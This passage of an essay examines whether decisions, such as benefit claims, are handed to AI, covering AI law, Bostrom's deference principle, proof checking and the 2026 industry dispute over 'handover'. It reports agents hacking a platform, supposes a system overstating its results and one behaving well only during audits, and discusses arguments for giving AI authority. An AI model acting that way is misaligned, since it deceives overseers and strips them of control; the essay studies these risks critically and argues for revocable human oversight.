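Some claimants may have to wait longer, because the amended act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs its model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design might therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

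The AI Act also doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 86, because dividing a year's income by 26 involves no AI. The older GDPR would still apply, so it gives people more protection than the AI Act when the system is simple.

### The United States and India

The United States has no general federal equivalent of these rights. Teachers and defendants can rely on the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, but the results vary, as the Houston and Wisconsin cases show. Anyone can also request government records under the Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws, whether or not a decision affects them, so these laws could in principle help the public examine a whole system. The GDPR mainly helps one person understand her own case.

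The Knight Institute's essay finds that records laws often don't cover the software governments use. The federal law covers only records that an agency controls, and a company that licenses a program to the government may keep control of the code. The law also exempts trade secrets. This matters because nearly half of the 157 uses of AI in one study of federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The essay recommends that governments require openness in their contracts, before they depend on a vendor.

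India's data protection law gives people a summary of their data and of how an organisation processes it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The summary might reveal a wrong address, but it needn't explain how the address led to a decision. When the organisation is a public body, people may learn more through India's Right to Information Act, which covers decision-making processes under the same work's interpretation. The woman at the benefits office could use the Act to ask how the office decides when to stop a payment, though she might still not learn why it stopped hers.

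## Does the argument get stronger as AI becomes more capable?

Most of the programs in these court cases were crude, so a defender of the argument could say they are a poor guide to AI that finds new theorems. Greater capability clearly supports step 2, that the system judges better than people do, and it can also support step 3, that people should believe its judgement. It does much less to support the later steps, which go from believing the system to giving it power.

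### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. He argues that its beliefs would probably be more accurate than ours on most topics, so we should "defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible". He calls this the principle of epistemic deference.

The words "probably", "on most topics" and "whenever feasible" all allow exceptions. The principle is also about opinions, not who should hold power. Bostrom introduces it while discussing what goals designers should give a superintelligence. Because people may be wrong about what they want or what is morally right, he suggests leaving part of the work of choosing those goals to the system, which may avoid their mistakes. He also considers having people review the system's plans before they take effect. Elsewhere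 in the book, he warns that a superintelligence might not share human values at all.

As a claim about belief, the principle gets stronger as the system improves. In the earlier track-record example, the official was right in 70 of her 340 disagreements with the system, or about one in five. Suppose a new system is right about 999 of the 1,000 claims, while she is still right about 700 and their errors are still independent. They would disagree on about 300 claims, and on average she would be right in fewer than one of them.

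Each time she disagrees with the system, the odds are about 430 to 1 against her. To overcome them, she would need evidence the system lacked, and that evidence would have to be more than 430 times as likely to turn up if she was right as if she was wrong. A letter from the hospital might be that strong, but a hunch about the claimant's manner wouldn't be.

### Keeping your own judgement in practice

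The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry about how deferring to algorithms affects the people who do it. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to judge particular situations well, which people develop only by using it. A manager who lets an algorithm screen job applicants gets less practice at judging them. They acknowledge the powerful objection that people mistreated by biased officials may care more about fair outcomes than about the officials' moral development.

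The principle of *epistemic heed*, an alternative to Bostrom's principle, is meant to satisfy both sides. It assumes a perfect superintelligence, which knows more than people do and shares their values. Someone who follows the principle first works out her own answer, then looks at the system's answer and the reasoning and data behind it. If the answers differ, she takes seriously that the system is better placed to know, and draws on both to decide.

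A critic could say this wastes effort if the system is right anyway. Defenders of the principle reply that people still walk and run when a car would be faster, because the exercise is good for them.

But people who walk for exercise put in the effort themselves, whereas a caseworker's mistakes harm claimants. If she overruled the new system in 30 of their 300 disagreements, about 30 people would get the wrong verdict. If she always ended up accepting the system's answer, she would get her practice and they would get the right verdict, but she would be deferring. She could practise just as well on claims that the office has already settled. The principle also assumes that she can follow the system's reasoning, which may not be possible if the system is opaque.

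But her practice is also useful because real systems aren't perfect, and a caseworker who can still judge a claim by herself is one of the few people who might notice that the system has started to make mistakes.

### Why people can accept a proof they can't follow

Suppose an AI system proves a new theorem about encryption, and the proof is so long and unfamiliar that hardly anyone can follow it. People who can't follow it can still have a good reason to accept it if a computer has checked it in a language called Lean.

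To use Lean, someone first states the theorem in a formal language. Each step of the proof has to follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the steps, or someone guessed them. Anyone who distrusts the kernel can write another one and check the proof with it.

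The method works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can check that 89 and 97 do.

Someone still has to read the formal theorem to check that it means what people think it means. A kernel can't check this, but reading the theorem is usually much less work than reading the proof.

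A proof also can't settle what people should do about its result. If the theorem showed that a common encryption method was weaker than experts had thought but still too strong to break, a government would have to decide how quickly to replace it. That decision depends on forecasts of better attacks and on how much risk is acceptable, and Lean can't check either.

### Could a benefits decision come with a proof?

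A caseworker could check part of a benefits decision without knowing how the system reached it. Suppose the office pays anyone who lives alone and earns less than £600 a month. A capable system might search thousands of documents and produce a short file containing payslips for £590, a hospital letter that explains why the claimant has a second address, and the rule that applies. The caseworker doesn't need to know how the system found the letter, because she can ring the hospital to confirm it. A program a few lines long could then confirm that the rule and the facts require the office to pay.

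The office could demand a similar file before stopping any payment. If the system flagged possible fraud but couldn't document it, an investigator would have to look for evidence. More capable AI would help, because it would find evidence that a weaker system or a busy caseworker would miss, and the claimant could still see the evidence and answer it.

However, this check shows only that a verdict follows from the stated rule and facts. Robodebt could have passed if someone had given the checker a rule that divided annual income by 26, because the division was correct even though the rule was unlawful. Some rules also use terms that people apply differently, such as "living together as a couple". A score of 0.91 comes with no file, and a random audit can measure how often such scores are right but can't show whether a particular score is right.

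Even less of a new law can be checked this way. A program could confirm that the figures in a tax bill are consistent, or that no household covered by its definitions would lose more than £50 a month. It couldn't confirm that the bill will create jobs, or that the jobs would be worth the cost to the people who pay. Elections and courts can establish whether lawmakers had the authority to pass the law and followed the correct procedure, but the law may still be bad even if they did.

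Another AI system might check the verdicts. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that AI powerful enough to make consequential decisions is also powerful enough to scrutinise them. But a second system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first gives 1,000 wrong verdicts a year. If the second catches 90 per cent of them, 100 remain. If the second learned from the same records as the first and catches only 20 per cent, 800 remain, and the office trusts them more because they passed a second check.

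Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it is small enough for people to inspect and does not depend on the model that found the proof. A second AI system would be a weaker safeguard, but the office could improve it by choosing one built by a different developer with different data, and could test it by planting errors for it to find.

### Why a more capable system may not be more trustworthy

A system can know the right answer without giving it or acting on it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goals could be. Bostrom had already suggested in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking. But its designers would still have to give it good motives.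 An accountant who understands tax law better than anyone is also unusually well placed to evade tax. In the delegation model described earlier, better information removes a system's errors but not the loss caused by its different aims.

A more capable system can also do more harm when it misbehaves. In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Less capable agents might have tried and failed.

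A system's reports on its own work might be unreliable too. Suppose the benefits office asks a system to design a better fraud model, and the system reports a 20 per cent gain in detected fraud when the true gain is 5 per cent. An office that relied on the report would be misled, whether the system had judged poorly or lied. The office could discover the error by testing the old and new models on the same random sample of claims. If a system did research that no person had done, there might be nothing to compare its results with.

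Testing may get harder as systems improve. A random audit of the fraud model is informative because the model scores an audited claim exactly as it scores any other. A system that could recognise an audit might behave well only during the audit, so the same record of good results would be weaker evidence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes an insider at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The insider thinks Anthropic is doing its best but has no plan yet for alignment, which means making AI behave as people intend, in the case of a superintelligence. Until someone has such a plan, Bostrom's principle that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinions has limited practical use, because they would have no reliable way to know whether its statements reflected those opinions.

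### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI after Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described the views of some Anthropic employees. According to people familiar with internal discussions, these employees think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They think that if AI had proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping people in control would make no sense and might even be wrong. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

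Executives at rival companies had already spoken against handing control to AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". According to The Straits Times, Altman also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

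Amodei answered in a post that NDTV Profit published in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted the claim, but argued that even if it were true, society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. Like Estlund, he denied that better decisions are enough to justify power.

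He also distinguished governing people from completing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating tasks will save many lives, but he would consider limits in some cases, such as when AI builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision or when automation takes people's jobs faster than they can adapt.

The distinction is useful, but many decisions involve both a task and an exercise of power. Checking the arithmetic on a benefits claim is a task, but stopping the payment is an exercise of power over the claimant. If a system does both at once, calling the whole process a task hides the fact that stopping the payment needs authorisation.

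Amodei's earlier remarks raise the same difficulty. Mills quotes him as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could mean driving or deciding who gets a transplant. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using values derived from humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of government. He has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions, so his views may be consistent. But the Straits Times notes that his post did not address the earlier remarks, and an Axios spokesperson told Castro that Axios stood by its report.

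### What the case for handing over gets right

Supporters of handing decisions to algorithms point to self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country, and careful trials show that self-driving cars would kill 200. Each year of delay would lead to 800 more deaths. It would be hard to justify those deaths by saying that nobody can explain why the software brakes when it does.

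Driving suits this argument unusually well. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, the police can count them, and people who dislike automated cars can often travel another way, whereas someone claiming benefits can't choose another benefits office. Still, the example shows that insisting on human control can do serious harm, possibly to people who didn't insist on it. A government facing a fast-moving epidemic might have good reason to act on a system's advice before anyone has had time to understand it.

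Some critics of handing over control also lack a clear alternative. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he knows of no better plan except not building superintelligent AI. He also points out that people already let AI make some decisions, such as when it writes their software. Amodei makes a related point about his rivals, whose products automate tasks much as Anthropic's do. This is a fair criticism of executives who promise human control without explaining how they would keep it, but the lack of a better plan doesn't make a handover legitimate.

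Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks the change could happen without anyone choosing it. Giving his own views in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than its human competitors. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to give the AI control, and competition pushes other companies to do the same. People might benefit enormously if the machines valued them, or they might become irrelevant. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said many people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

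### Could citizens vote to defer?

A vote could give a system democratic authority, which accuracy can't, because its power would then come from the citizens' decision. Democracies already delegate power this way. The British Parliament lets the Bank of England set interest rates, although few voters could follow the Bank's models. The elected government sets the inflation target, and Parliament can take the power back. Parliament could similarly let a system choose which benefit claims to investigate, using aims and limits that ministers had published.

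A vote to hand over all political decisions permanently would be different. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that respect for freedom doesn't require society to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the contract would end the freedom that gave his choice its importance. A permanent handover would also bind people who had voted against it and people not yet born.

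The journalist Ezra Klein describes such a bargain in a *New York Times* essay. He asks whether Americans would press a button that made them richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, if it also made China so advanced that Americans could barely understand what was happening at the frontier and could never regain control. In the future that some AI developers hope for, he writes, AI would take China's place.

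Surveys give some evidence of what people want, but they don't settle how people would vote. Castro reports that a USC Annenberg survey in November 2026 found broad support for greater oversight of AI, but someone could want strict oversight and still be happy for AI to check benefit claims. An earlier Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. In the same survey, 77 per cent were worried about electricity costs, so this opposition may have little to do with who makes decisions. A more useful survey would have separate questions about AI that gives advice, AI that completes tasks and AI that makes binding decisions, and would test whether people's answers depended on being able to change their minds later.

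### Keeping the choice revocable

A legal right to take power back from AI does little good if nobody can use it. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) considers AI that carries out every task flawlessly but has no authority to choose its own goals, and compares relying on it to electing representatives. If citizens can no longer understand, criticise or replace their representatives, they have a democracy only in name. Each time people successfully delegate a task, they can also lose a chance to practise the judgement they would need to stop delegating. An official right to refuse doesn't help much if people who use it face delays, suspicion or worse service.

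*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that as AI replaces human work and thinking, it can weaken the ways people control institutions, including voting and consumer choice. A government that depended less on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, would have less reason to listen to them. People might therefore keep the right to vote against a system even as their votes lose much of their influence.

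Some of these losses are easy to measure. Suppose the benefits office needs 100 caseworkers to decide its claims without the system, and an experienced caseworker can train four recruits a year. If the office keeps 20 caseworkers, it can return to human decisions in a year. If it keeps five, it will have 25 after one year and 125 after two. If it keeps none, it first has to find someone who still knows the job well enough to train recruits.

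The staff who stay need to decide real claims to keep their skills. The office could give them a random sample to decide without seeing the system's verdicts, then have the system check their decisions before they take effect, so that claimants aren't harmed by staff mistakes. The office could also use the disagreements to test the system regularly.

Someone must also be willing to switch the system off. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that officials may find it convenient to blame an expert system, and that an official who overrides one risks being blamed herself if things go wrong. A law could reduce this pressure by making the system's authority expire every two years unless Parliament renewed it. The system's use could then end without anyone having to prove that it had failed. For the renewal vote to be a meaningful check, members would need evidence from auditors independent of the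 system and its vendor.

The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* asks whether people can withdraw any powerful system's access and whether a human can actually stop it. The office could test this by switching its system off for a week each year. If payments stopped because nobody else could make them, Parliament would know before the next vote that it no longer had a real choice.
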